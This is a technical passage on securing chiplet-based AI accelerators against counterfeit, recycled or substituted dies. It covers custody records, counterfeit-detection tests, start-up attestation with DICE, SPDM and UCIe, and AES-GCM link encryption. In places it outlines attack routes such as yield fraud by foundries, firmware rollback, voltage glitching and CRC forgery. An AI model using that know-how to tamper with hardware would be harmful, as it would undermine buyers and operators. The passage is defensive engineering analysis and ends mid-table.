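A custody record lists everyone who has held a die, from the foundry to the integrator. Samuel (2026), in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, argues that the record should state who owns the die at each stage and who may install keys and firmware, and that every handover should include a cryptographic check. Samuel gives no data on how well such records work or what they cost, and works for Cadence, which sells products for this purpose.

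Good custody records make it harder to slip in a recycled die, because the seller has to explain where it came from. They can also expose surplus production. Akhoundov mentions that Omnetics, a connector maker, learned that distributors were offering more of its product than it had ever made. But a custody record describes a shipment, so someone can swap the dies in a tray without changing the paperwork.

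Counting also fails if the foundry lies about its scrap. Suppose a designer orders 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. If 70% of the dies work, the foundry should deliver 42,000. A dishonest foundry could report that only 65% worked, deliver 39,000 and sell the other 3,000. Yields vary enough that the designer might not notice. To rule this out, the designer would need the raw test results and proof that the foundry had destroyed the rejects.

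Serial numbers link each die to its records. During wafer testing, the tester can write the die's lot, wafer and position on the wafer into fuses as a serial number, and save the test results under that number. HBM stacks that follow the industry standard also report a manufacturer and a serial number through a test port. Once a die is on a tester, reading its number takes a moment. The integrator can then look for duplicate numbers, rejected dies, dies reported as scrapped and dies meant for another product.

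A serial number is not secret, though, so a cloner can copy one from a genuine die. If the copy arrives first, the genuine die looks like the duplicate. The keys and PUFs described in the previous section prevent this if the maker enrolled the die before it left the factory.

When the records have gaps, the integrator has to rely on tests. The main standard is AS6171, SAE's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018). The current revision, AS6171A, dates from 18 April 2018. It applies once a buyer has decided to use parts that it cannot trace to the original manufacturer, that come from a broker or independent distributor, or that raise some other suspicion. ERAI's *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081* (2017) describes the standard's five risk levels, each with its own sequence of tests. The latest revision of AS5553,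 a companion standard for avoiding counterfeits, is SAE's *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts; Avoidance, Detection, Mitigation, and Disposition* (2025).

These standards fit accelerators poorly. An integrator that buys dies directly from the foundry doesn't deal with a broker, so AS6171 may never be applied, even if the foundry is dishonest. Vashistha and colleagues found no universal standard for chiplet security and no independent body to check chiplets.

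### Electrical tests

The foundry or a test company presses fine probes against each die's contacts, applies known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This finds dies that don't work, run too slowly or draw too much current. Testing a die at the speeds and temperatures of its claimed grade may also reveal that it has been remarked.

Vashistha and colleagues list three obstacles for an integrator who wants to repeat the test: it takes time and money for every type of die, it requires wafer-level test equipment, and the die's maker may refuse to share the test patterns. In a memory stack, the probes reach only the bottom die, so the dies above have to be tested through it.

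Overproduced dies and good clones pass electrical tests, and so do many recycled dies, which may work normally for a while and then fail early. Of the suspect counterfeits reported to ERAI in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two-thirds of those with a reported result had passed. The true share could be higher, because laboratories often leave successful tests out of their reports, according to Akhoundov. It could also be lower, because ERAI classifies a part whose only known problem is a failed electrical test as faulty, not counterfeit.

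Longer tests find more weak parts. SAE's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2016) includes temperature cycling and burn-in, which runs parts hot for a long time so that weak ones fail. The US military's usual burn-in lasts 160 hours at 125 °C, which occupies equipment for nearly a week and shortens the life of good parts.

### Detecting earlier use

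Transistors slow down with use, so a die can include a sensor that tracks its own aging. A common design, the silicon odometer, has two identical ring oscillators. One runs whenever the die does, while the other stays off except during measurements. Both start at about the same speed, and the gap between their speeds grows with the hours of use. Reading the sensor is quick, but the designer has to include it from the start. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) states that the vast majority of chips have no such circuit.

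Williams, Lind and colleagues developed a test for used chips that uses only ordinary SRAM. A memory cell that holds a 0 for a long time becomes more likely to start up as a 1, and vice versa. Software stores more zeros than ones, so the start-up pattern of a used chip drifts towards ones. The researchers measured the start-up patterns of 18 new microcontrollers of one model, switching each on 51 times. They then artificially aged chips with heat and high voltage while running typical programs.

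| Simulated age | Correctly classified, software unknown | Correctly classified, software known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| 5 years | 84.1% | 92.0% |

When the software was unknown, the test missed 27% of chips that had been used for five months. These chips were microcontrollers with only 512 bytes of SRAM. An accelerator has far more, which should make the average more precise, but its memory contents change constantly and may leave a weaker imprint. The method does not apply to the DRAM in memory stacks, which has no pairs of inverters to wear unevenly.

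Isaka, Shintani and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection*, looked for wear by comparing neighbouring ring oscillators on the same chip, which requires no new chip as a reference. Manufacturing variation changes gradually across a die, so neighbouring oscillators should run at nearly the same speed, but earlier use slows some more than others. They bought 35 FPGAs from several distributors and aged nine of them at 135 °C for between one and six hours. They then measured 42,112 oscillators on each chip and compared adjacent columns. The method recognised the fresh chips and the aged ones, except those with very short use.

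With no more than 35 fresh chips tested, the true false-alarm rate could be about 8%, at 95% confidence, even if the test produced no false alarms. That rate would be far too high for routine screening. The approach is also easiest on FPGAs, because the tester can load oscillators into them, whereas the designer of an accelerator would have to build them in. An accelerator also contains many copies of the same arithmetic unit, all used about equally, so neighbouring columns might age together and hide the difference the test looks for.

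No ageing test would detect an overproduced die, a new clone or a memory stack that smugglers had pried off an unused processor.

### Imaging and destructive sampling

Optical microscopes show scratches, solder residue, damaged contacts and chipped edges. They are the obvious choice for finding a die that someone has removed from a package, unless it has been cleaned well. X-rays pass through silicon easily and show the metal connections, including missing or misshapen solder bumps. Neither method can distinguish an authorised die from a surplus one, and an X-ray image does not show how transistors have aged. Ultrasound works better for finding cracks and separated layers inside a memory stack.

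Imaging is most useful with a genuine sample for comparison, and cameras can automate part of the work. Slides by CALCE (2026), a University of Maryland research centre, list computer vision for inspection among the main themes of counterfeit detection in 2024 and 2025.

A laboratory has to destroy a die to see its circuits. Technicians grind or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. TechInsights carried out such structural and materials analyses on the Micron memory stack from an NVIDIA server. According to Vashistha and colleagues, reconstructing a complete circuit is slow and error-prone, needs highly skilled engineers and wastes many samples during preparation. Comparing only the transistor layer with the original layout is faster. This exposes most clones and can help find trojans, but the die's designer may not be willing to share the layout.

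Destructive tests only work on samples. If a fraction p of a large batch is bad, the chance that n random dies include at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a batch is bad, a sample of 59 dies has a 95% chance of including a bad one. If one die in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 100 has only a 10% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. At the Shenzhen price of $4,000 each, destroying 3,000 memory stacks would cost $12 million before laboratory fees. Sampling can therefore reveal that a whole batch is cloned, but it will probably miss a few substituted dies.

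### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an integrator screens 100,000 dies, of which one in 1,000 is bad. The test catches 95% of bad dies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad dies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good dies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of bad dies, s the share of them that the test catches and f the share of good dies that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

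ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The answer depends heavily on p. In a suspicious broker's batch with one bad die in ten, 91% of the same test's alarms would be correct. This is a good reason for AS6171 to focus on parts of doubtful origin. For dies bought directly from the maker, p is presumably much lower, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

The test is useful despite its many false alarms. The example package has eleven parts, so if one part in 1,000 is bad, about 1.1% of packages contain at least one bad part. After screening, five bad dies remain among 98,906, and the share of affected packages falls to about 0.06%. If the integrator throws away everything the test flags, 999 good dies are lost.

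A second test on the flagged dies would clear most of these good dies. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would again flag 90 of the 95 bad dies but only 10 of the 999 good ones, so 90% of the dies still flagged would be bad. About ten bad dies would now get through instead of five. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because two tests for wear will tend to miss the same lightly used dies. A better second test would look for something else, such as solder residue or a gap in the custody record.

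### What bonding hides

The integrator mounts each compute die face down, with its circuits and solder bumps against the interposer, and fills the gap with resin. Probes can then no longer touch the die's own contacts, and any residue or scratches on its face are permanently hidden. The back of the die remains visible until the lid goes on.

Imaging is also harder after assembly. An ordinary X-ray image superimposes the bumps, the interposer's wires and the substrate. Vashistha and colleagues note that acoustic microscopes cannot resolve the tiny bumps between a die and the interposer, and that some changes may be hard to find without opening the package. They also warn that tests of the finished system may miss a die that is out of specification, since it may work well enough alongside the others.

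An integrator that finds one bad die in the example package after bonding will usually have to scrap ten good parts with it, because removing the die risks damaging its neighbours and the interposer. The integrator can examine a suspect die only through the electrical connections that the designers left accessible, unless it is willing to sacrifice the package.

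## Checking every die and its firmware at start-up

Assembly hides the dies from inspectors but also connects them, so the package can check its own parts. Each time the example package powers on, its security chiplet compares each die with the records made before and during assembly, checks the firmware the die is about to run, and keeps the main links closed until everything matches.

### From power-on to open links

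The start-up could go as follows:

1. The security chiplet runs a small program from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the signature on the security chiplet's own firmware and then starts it.
2. The security chiplet looks for the other dies over a slow management connection, separate from the main links. It compares what it finds with the integrator's list. A missing or unknown part stops the start-up.
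3. Each die answers a fresh nonce, using the key on record for it.
4. Each die reports its lifecycle state, which must be normal operation with the debug ports locked.
5. The security chiplet fetches the firmware for each die from storage outside the package, checks its signature and version, and passes it on.
6. Each die starts its firmware and reports the hash and the security settings.
7. If every report matches the expected values, the security chiplet lets the dies open the main links.

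The security chiplet has no direct connection to the memory stacks, so it must verify the compute dies before checking the stacks through them. A stack that provides only a serial number cannot respond to a nonce.

The lifecycle check can detect a die whose test or debug ports are still open, which hashes and signatures can miss. Engineers need these ports during manufacture to read a die's memory and change its settings. A die with an open port can run approved firmware and report the right hash, yet still let anyone who connects to the port read its secrets. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, notes that some security states are designed to give an outside operator full access for debugging or fault analysis. A die that was returned to its maker for fault analysis and then leaked onto the market could be in such a state.

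The checks also have to fit the links' timing. Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter (2025) explain in *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures* that UCIe gives two connected dies a window on the scale of milliseconds to bring up their link. If one die is still waiting for a security check when the window closes, the link times out. A slow check therefore has to finish before the dies begin to set up the link. Some proposed checks are slow. A comparison in *AuthenTree* gives 280 milliseconds for one earlier scheme and 1 to 10 milliseconds for another.

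### Secure boot, measured boot and old firmware

In secure boot, each stage of the start-up checks the signature on the next stage and halts if it is wrong. This keeps unsigned firmware out but gives an outsider no evidence of what is running. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, stores the hash where later software cannot alter it, and then runs the next stage whatever the hash was. The stored hashes provide evidence of what is running, but they only help if somebody checks them before trusting the device.

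Most designs both check the firmware's signature and record its hash. Caliptra's ROM does both before starting the Caliptra firmware, which needs signatures from the vendor and the device's owner. If the owner has registered a key in the fuses, someone who steals only the vendor's signing key cannot run malicious firmware, but the owner's signature gives no protection when the owner is the attacker.

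Caliptra can store only eight measurements before its main firmware is running. If the surrounding chip makes more, it must turn off attestation until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

Rollback attacks exploit flaws in old but properly signed firmware. To stop them, the maker puts a security version number inside the signed image and raises that number whenever it fixes a serious flaw. The die keeps a minimum number m in fuses and runs an image with number v only if v ≥ m. Once an update works reliably, the die burns more fuses to raise m to v. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse with ordinary equipment, so the die will keep rejecting images with lower numbers.

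This protection has drawbacks. Each die has a limited number of fuses, and once m has gone up, the maker cannot withdraw a faulty update by returning to the old version. Makers therefore have reason to delay raising m, which leaves the flawed version usable in the meantime. An owner who wants to keep a flaw can also refuse the update, so that m never rises. Only an outside check can catch this. Caliptra's certificates make one possible by listing both the firmware's number and the number in the fuses. They also include a hash that covers the fuse that turns off rollback protection.

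A package with several dies also needs a rule about which firmware versions can run together, because Arm's warning about mismatched versions applies even if each version is acceptable alone. If the security chiplet and the two compute dies could each run any of five signed versions, there would be 125 combinations, and the integrator will have tested only a few. The integrator can sign a list of the tested combinations, and the security chiplet can reject any others.

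### Keys that depend on the firmware

Altered firmware could report the hash of the approved version. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, prevents this by making the die's signing key depend on the firmware.

Each die has a unique device secret (UDS), which only the hardware and the ROM can use. Before the first piece of firmware runs, the ROM combines this secret with the firmware's hash and the die's security state to get a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI). The first firmware does the same for the second. In outline, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

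CDI₁ = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware₁) ‖ security state)

CDI₂ = HMAC(CDI₁, H(firmware₂))

In Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, each later layer uses the current Compound Device Identifier (CDI) in place of the device secret. The die derives a key pair for each layer from that layer's CDI, and the layer below signs a certificate for it that includes the firmware's hash.

Changing one bit of the first firmware changes CDI₁ and therefore the key. The altered firmware cannot work out the old key because the device secret is already inaccessible. It still receives a valid certificate, but the certificate contains the wrong hash. Changing the security state has the same effect, so unlocking a debug port also gives the die a different key. Google's profile also uses these secrets for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only the same device can decrypt it. A security chiplet could seal the keys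 it shares with other dies and store them in ordinary flash memory outside the package.

DICE records the firmware that the die loaded, but an attacker who later exploits a flaw in that firmware may change how it behaves. An attacker who takes over a running layer has its CDI and can sign false certificates for every layer above. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) lists this as a known risk of letting a device issue its own certificates. A firmware update can repair the damage, because the fixed version gets its key from the layer below, which the attacker did not control.

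Theft of the device secret itself is worse, and a dishonest factory could keep a copy. Caliptra has two 16-byte slots that a new owner can fill with random values to create a new identity. Anyone who copied the secret earlier cannot derive the new keys, provided the owner registers the device through a secure channel.

### Checking certificates with SPDM

SPDM, the protocol named in the title of DMTF's paper, defines how one component can check another. DMTF, an industry body that sets computer management standards, wrote it for server components such as processors and plug-in cards, but the same messages can work between dies. In the example package, the security chiplet would send the requests and a compute die would respond.

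The security chiplet and the die first agree on a protocol version, the features they will use and the cryptographic algorithms. The die then sends its certificate chain, which runs from the maker's root certificate through any intermediate ones to the die's own. With DICE, the chain continues with certificates for the firmware layers. The security chiplet checks each signature with the public key from the certificate above, and checks that it trusts the root.

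Certificates are public and an impostor can copy them, so a valid certificate chain alone does not prove a die's identity. The security chiplet therefore sends the die a nonce, and the die uses the private key matching the last certificate to sign a response that covers the nonce. The security chiplet can then request signed measurements of the die's firmware and settings. The two can also establish keys to protect later messages.

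Most of these messages are optional. DMTF's rules allow a simple component to report measurements without being able to sign anything, and the side that sends the requests has to decide whether to accept unsigned measurements. An integrator that buys a die "with SPDM support" should therefore find out which parts of SPDM it supports.

The disadvantage of certificates is that every die needs circuitry for public-key arithmetic, and signatures designed to resist quantum computers need more of it. Caliptra's certificates already carry both a conventional signature and a quantum-resistant one. *AuthenTree* reports that an earlier scheme with quantum-resistant key exchange and signatures needs 76,999 lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, while its own scheme, built around a hash function, needs 1,740. A large compute die has room for either, but a small die that only handles input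 and output may not.

### What UCIe provides, version by version

The first versions of UCIe, from 2022 and August 2023, dealt mainly with the links between dies. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) outlined a security design for later versions. An "anchor die" would hold the main root of trust and handle secure boot and attestation, and every other die would have a smaller root of trust. Secret keys should be encrypted whenever they pass between dies. The consortium also ruled out management protocols that would need a processor in every die, which favours simple hash-based checks over certificates.

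Version 2.0 followed in August 2024, according to a talk by Das Sharma (2024), who chairs the consortium. This version added a management fabric, a network for finding, configuring, testing and updating dies from different vendors. Its management director coordinates the package and serves as the root of trust for management. All of this is optional, according to Das Sharma in *UCIe 2.0 Specification*. The simplest dedicated management connection needs four bumps and carries 800 megabits per second each way.

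UCIe 3.0, released in August 2025 (StorageNewsletter, 2025), standardises how dies get their first firmware. As Das Sharma describes in *UCIe 3.0 Specification*, a director die loads firmware from outside the package, sets up the management network and sends each of the other dies its initial firmware. Those dies then start from that firmware and can request more. In the example package, the security chiplet would be the director. Sending a 4-megabyte image at 800 megabits per second would take 40 milliseconds, ignoring overhead.

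With this arrangement, the other dies don't need their own flash memory, which an attacker could rewrite. But they all depend on the director, so each die should still check its firmware's signature itself. Version 3.0 also extends the reach of the management wires to 100 millimetres, so the director can connect directly to each die without other dies relaying its messages.

Identity and state reporting came in an engineering change notice, an amendment to the standard, which UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* summarises. The notice has three parts:

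- The Chiplet Trust Agent (CTA) is a hardened module inside each die. It provides security services and derives keys that it shares with a Security Director elsewhere in the package.
- Chiplet Security State and Control (CSSC) reports the die's lifecycle state and gives standard control over its test and debug ports. The states cover manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life.
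- Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State (TRoCS) lets the Security Director verify, with shared-key cryptography, that a die is in the expected state. It can do so during start-up and again while the package is running.

The UCIe Consortium announced UCIe 4.0 on 12 November 2026 in a press release that TechPowerUp published as *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*. UCIe 4.0 includes TRoCS and integrity protection for management messages.

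UCIe 4.0 is backward compatible, so a package built to it may contain an older die with no trust agent. Nothing in the consortium's public summary requires TRoCS in every die. An integrator that wants these checks has to ask for them when it buys each die and set the security chiplet to reject any die that doesn't support them. Otherwise an attacker could substitute a die that identifies itself as too old for the check.

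### The cheaper check with a shared key

The full UCIe specifications are available only on request, so the exchange below is a sketch built from the components the consortium names publicly (key derivation, HMAC and comparison with an expected state). The real messages may differ. The sketch assumes the security chiplet and the trust agent of a compute die already share a base key K.

1. Both sides derive a key for this one purpose: R = HMAC(K, "state report" ‖ die identifier).
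2. The security chiplet sends a random 16-byte nonce N.
3. The trust agent collects the die's state s, consisting of its lifecycle state, debug settings, firmware hash and security version. It returns t = HMAC(R, N ‖ s).
4. The security chiplet holds the expected state s\* and computes t\* = HMAC(R, N ‖ s\*). It accepts the die if t = t\*.

The die sends only the 32 bytes of t, not the state itself. If the values differ, the security chiplet can detect a fault but cannot identify it without also requesting s. An impostor without the key has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing t. The trust agent must read the state directly from the hardware, because altered firmware could otherwise supply the expected values.

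With the hash function SHA-256 and about 38 bytes of state, each HMAC takes four passes through the hash circuit. The circuit in *AuthenTree* takes 96 cycles per pass, so each HMAC would take about 0.4 microseconds at 1 gigahertz. The die needs no certificates or public-key arithmetic. SPDM offers a similar option, which uses knowledge of a pre-shared key instead of a certificate to prove identity.

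Because the keys are shared, an owner who extracts them from the security chiplet can imitate any die in the package, and an outsider given a key to check reports could also forge those reports.

Using both methods would make sense for the example package. The security chiplet would check each compute die's certificate once, at assembly, and agree on a shared key with that die. Later start-ups would use the quick exchange, and the dies would sign reports only when somebody outside the package asked for them.

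### One authority or several

UCIe's design puts one die in charge. The main argument for this is consistency. If every die applied its own rules on versions, debugging and revoked certificates, an attacker could look for gaps between them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* makes this argument at length and proposes a full root of trust in one main security chiplet and lighter ones in the rest. The article was written to promote products from Rambus, which sells both kinds, but the argument is sound, and the consortium had reached a similar design by 2023.

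Critics object that a single authority is a single point of failure. Two academic proposals try to do without a dedicated security chiplet by using multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

SAFE-SiP (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) mainly protects the die makers' secrets. Each die has an identifying bit string that a dishonest integrator could copy to pass off surplus dies as genuine. The die therefore replaces each bit with a longer random-looking label, a technique called garbling, and hashes the result. The decision still rests with a single trusted die belonging to the integrator, which compares the outcome with what the maker supplied.

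At later start-ups, the trusted die compares new hashes with the first accepted ones, which it stores in permanent memory. This works only if the garbled value is the same each time, but an attacker can record and replay a value that never changes. Tashdid and colleagues rely on fresh random labels to prevent replay, but do not explain how the stored hashes would then match.

*AuthenTree*, by the same three researchers, spreads the decision across several dies supplied by the integrator. These dies first authenticate each other and then jointly check the rest. If a die fails, a different group checks it again, over other wires where possible. A die that fails over every route is probably bad, while failure over only one route suggests a faulty connection.

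| | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts or rejects a die | One trusted die | A group of dies |
| Added area | 1.15% to 7.92% | 0.48% to 2.02% |
| Added power | 2.1% to 34% | 0.13% to 1.83% |
| Time for one check | 160 to 192 cycles at 100 MHz, or up to 1.9 microseconds | 96 cycles at 1 GHz, or about 0.1 microseconds |

These figures are estimates, not measurements from a finished chip. In both cases, the researchers wrote the circuit in a hardware description language and used software to translate it into the cells of a 14-nanometre library, which allowed them to estimate area, power and speed. The percentages depend mostly on the size of the design the circuit is added to. AuthenTree adds about 7,000 square micrometres to each of the five designs tested, which is 0.48% of the largest and 2.02% of the smallest. All five are open-source designs of at most 1.5 square millimetres.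 On a compute die of 800 square millimetres, the same circuit would take up less than 0.001% of the area.

A real check could take longer than the claimed limit of 1 microsecond. The 96 cycles cover the hash calculation, but the check also has to read the die's identity and exchange messages with several other dies.

The security tests also provide little evidence about the protocol. The researchers flip bits in the input, or leave out one die's contribution, and find that the final hash changes completely, but this would happen with any sound hash function. The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a threshold number of dies is enough to accept a part. If one missing contribution makes the check fail, one malicious die can keep the whole package from starting. The scheme does not check for trojans, which the researchers leave to separate tests.

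Voting also helps only if the voters are unlikely to fail together. Suppose the security chiplet and the two compute dies in the example package vote, and two votes are enough to accept a part. If each die has an independent probability p = 1% of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%

That is over thirty times better than trusting one die. But the two compute dies have the same design and come from the same foundry, so a trojan in one is probably in the other. If they are always compromised together, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting a majority, and voting is no safer than relying on the security chiplet alone. Voting would work better in a package with dies from many independent companies, but such packages hardly exist yet.

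### If the security chiplet is compromised

An attacker might gain control of the security chiplet through a firmware flaw, a trojan or a swap during assembly. The chiplet could then accept any die, send old firmware to the other dies and sign a false report that nothing is wrong. SPDM has no defence against this, and DMTF states that a compromise of the trusted hardware and software behind SPDM reports is undetectable.

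The damage depends on how the other dies identify themselves. If they share keys with the security chiplet, the attacker can imitate all of them, but if each has its own private key, the attacker cannot forge their signatures. An outsider can then send a nonce to each compute die through the security chiplet, which only relays the messages, and check the signed replies against the makers' certificates. The security chiplet still decides whether the package starts, but the outsider no longer has to rely on the security chiplet's report alone.

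A compromised security chiplet might forward the nonces to genuine dies in a different package. If the integrator signed a list of which dies belong together, the chiplet could pass the check only with dies on that list, but the list would not prove that those dies are doing the computing. Proving that requires making the compute dies depend on their own security chiplet, which a later section covers.

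The dies can also check the security chiplet. SPDM allows authentication in both directions, so a compute die could keep its links closed until it had authenticated the security chiplet. This would detect a substitute chiplet, but it would detect compromised firmware on a genuine one only if the compute die also checked the firmware's hash.

Another approach is to make the root of trust easier to examine. Caliptra's circuit design and firmware are public, and the security firm NCC Group (2023) audited the code that manages its DICE identities. The auditors did not have the latest draft of the relevant standard, which was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group. Publishing the design also does not prove that the foundry made the circuit as published. Caliptra's threat model excludes every attack that requires taking the lid off the package, so it does not cover an owner with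 a laboratory.

For the example package, the best choice seems to be a single security chiplet that makes the decisions, with separate signing keys in the compute dies so that outsiders can check those dies directly. This gives most of the benefit of distributed trust without requiring near-identical dies to vote.

### Refusing good packages

Start-up checks will sometimes reject good parts. The arithmetic is the same as for failed key rebuilds. If each of a package's eleven checks wrongly rejects a good part once in a million times, a fleet of 100,000 packages will average about 1.1 wrongly rejected packages per restart, with about a 67% chance of at least one. At one error in 10,000 checks, the fleet would lose about 110 packages at every restart, which few operators would tolerate.

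Retrying clears most random errors, but it also helps an attacker who uses voltage glitches to make the security chiplet skip a comparison, though not one who has to guess a 32-byte code. If each glitch has a 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The security chiplet should therefore allow a few quick retries and then impose a long delay.

If real substitutions are much rarer than one package in 100,000, nearly every refusal to start will be a false alarm, and operators will want a way to start the package anyway. An override the owner can use alone would let a dishonest owner start a package with a substituted die. A safer override would require the integrator to sign an approval that names the package and is valid only for it, after somebody has examined the package.

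## Protecting the traffic between dies

The start-up checks don't cover what crosses the wires after the main links open. Someone with access to the wiring could copy a model's weights as they pass between dies, or change a command on its way to the security chiplet.

Protecting a link can have four aims. Secrecy stops an eavesdropper from reading the data. Integrity lets the receiver detect alterations, and replay protection lets it reject old messages sent again. The fourth is assurance that the right die is at the other end, which comes from authenticating it before agreeing on keys. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, many ciphers XOR the data with a secret stream of bits, so an attacker can flip a bit of the decrypted data by flipping the same bit of the encrypted data, without having to read either.

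### Scrambling and error-detecting codes

Fast links often scramble their data. The sender XORs it with a pseudorandom sequence to avoid long runs of identical bits, which are hard to receive reliably. The UCIe Consortium places scrambling in the physical layer, next to functions such as repairing faulty wires. Bhatnagar and colleagues present it as a defence that makes probing far more difficult. It may slow down someone who looks only at raw voltages, but it isn't encryption. It uses no secret key, so anyone who has the specification can generate the same sequence and remove it.

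Links also add a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short value that reveals accidental errors so that the sender can retransmit. Standards documents often call this retransmission "replay", but it has nothing to do with replay attacks. A CRC doesn't stop deliberate changes because it is linear. Ignoring a fixed starting value,

CRC(m ⊕ d) = CRC(m) ⊕ CRC(d)

An attacker can alter a message and still pass the CRC check by flipping the message bits marked in d and the check-value bits marked in CRC(d). Some UCIe formats omit the check. According to Das Sharma, the links between vertically stacked dies in UCIe 2.0 have no CRC or retransmission because accidental errors on them are rare enough not to require either.

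### Authenticated encryption, step by step

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key. Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM) uses it both to encrypt a message and to compute a message authentication code, called the tag. On a link from die A to die B, it works as follows:

1. The dies authenticate each other and agree on a new session key K and a starting value for a counter n. Traffic from B to A has its own key and counter.
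2. Die A encrypts each 16-byte block Pᵢ of the data as Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(n, i + 1).
3. Die A computes the tag. Let H = AES_K(0), and let X₁ to X_m be the blocks of the unencrypted header, the encrypted data and their lengths. With addition and multiplication in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the tag is T = (X₁·Hᵐ + X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ + … + X_m·H) ⊕ AES_K(n, 1).
4. Die A sends the header, the encrypted data and the tag. It doesn't send n, because B keeps its own count.
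5. Die B computes the tag from what it received and its own n, and compares the two tags. If they match, the data is genuine.
6. Both dies add one to n.

A replayed message fails because die A made its tag with an earlier value of n. Deleting or reordering messages also causes a mismatch between the two counts.

The counter must never repeat under the same key. If it does, the XOR of the two encrypted messages equals the XOR of the two originals, and the two tags give an equation in which H is the only unknown. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that even one repetition could let attackers infer the secret key. The key they would learn is H, not K, but H is enough to forge tags.

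This mistake is most likely after a restart. If the key survives a restart but the counter returns to its starting value, the die encrypts new data with a keystream it has already used. Using new session keys at every start-up prevents this. Rambus' *ICE-IP-63 High-Speed Inline Cipher Engine* describes a commercial AES-GCM engine that leaves the counter values and the lifetime of keys to the surrounding system, so a designer can still use a sound engine insecurely.

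Long-running links need new keys too. Under one key, AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, whereas a random stream would occasionally repeat a block. After q blocks, an attacker's advantage in telling AES output from a random stream is at most about q²/2¹²⁹. The main link in the example package carries 5 terabytes, or about 3.1 × 10¹¹ blocks, per second each way. Changing the key every 15 minutes keeps q below about 2⁴⁸ and the advantage to about one in nine billion. The dies can agree on the next key in advance and switch at a marked point, so traffic doesn't have to stop.

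### Link encryption in PCIe and CXL

Two established standards work this way. PCI Express (PCIe) connects processors to plug-in cards, and Compute Express Link (CXL), which builds on it, lets processors and devices share memory. Both offer Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys and 96-bit tags. *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) describes how the two ends authenticate and exchange keys through SPDM, then, for CXL's memory traffic, keep a 64-bit counter that never crosses the link. In PCIe, a bit in each packet's prefix signals when the receiver should change keys, according to *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices* (Soni, 2021).

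One tag can cover several flits, the fixed-size units in which CXL sends data. In containment mode, the receiver holds the data until it has checked the tag. In skid mode, it passes the data on at once and checks later, which is faster but may let the processor act on altered data before the receiver detects the change. *The Evolution of CXL.CacheMem IDE* (ShuWang, 2025) gives the spacing for CXL 3.x as one tag per 2 flits of 256 bytes in containment mode and one per 32 in skid mode. A 12-byte tag adds 2.3% to the traffic in containment mode and 0.15% in skid mode. In skid mode, at least 8 kibibytes of altered data could get through before the check.

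After a failed check, the receiver drops all protected traffic until the link resets, which erases the keys. Accidental errors would have the same effect if they reached this stage. If one bit in 10¹⁵ arrived wrong, a link at 5 terabytes per second would fail every 25 seconds. The receiver therefore checks the CRC first and has damaged flits resent before IDE processes them. But an attacker can still shut down the link by altering a flit and recomputing its CRC to match. Makaram and Harriman treat such denial of service as outside IDE's scope.

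Protection also depends on whether the traffic passes through another component. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, explains that PCIe's "link streams" protect a direct connection and fail to start if somebody has inserted a switch. Its "selective streams" can cross a switch, which cannot decrypt them. CXL protects cache and memory traffic only on direct connections, so a die that relays this traffic for its neighbours handles it unencrypted. IDE also doesn't hide how much data crosses a link or when. PCIe packet headers were originally unencrypted, but PCIe 6.0 can encrypt part of them.

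IDE does not determine who controls the device at the end of the link. In a cloud data centre, the operator's management software could change a device's settings while a customer is using it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) addresses this for PCIe. The customer's protected virtual machine authenticates the device, sets up its own share of it and locks those settings, and the device must report any tampering with them. CXL has a counterpart called TSP. According to *Introducing the CXL 3.X Specification* (Natu, 2025), CXL 3.1 extended TSP to accelerators. Inside a package, these protocols are more useful for a die that behaves like a plug-in card, such as a network die, than for two compute dies that work as one processor.

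### What UCIe itself specifies

The protection available on a UCIe link depends on the kind of traffic it carries. UCIe can carry PCIe, CXL or a "streaming" protocol of the designer's choice. Version 4.0 added UCIe.mem, a protocol for links between processors and the logic dies that control memory.

| Traffic | Protection listed in UCIe's public summaries | Possible source of encryption |
|---|---|---|
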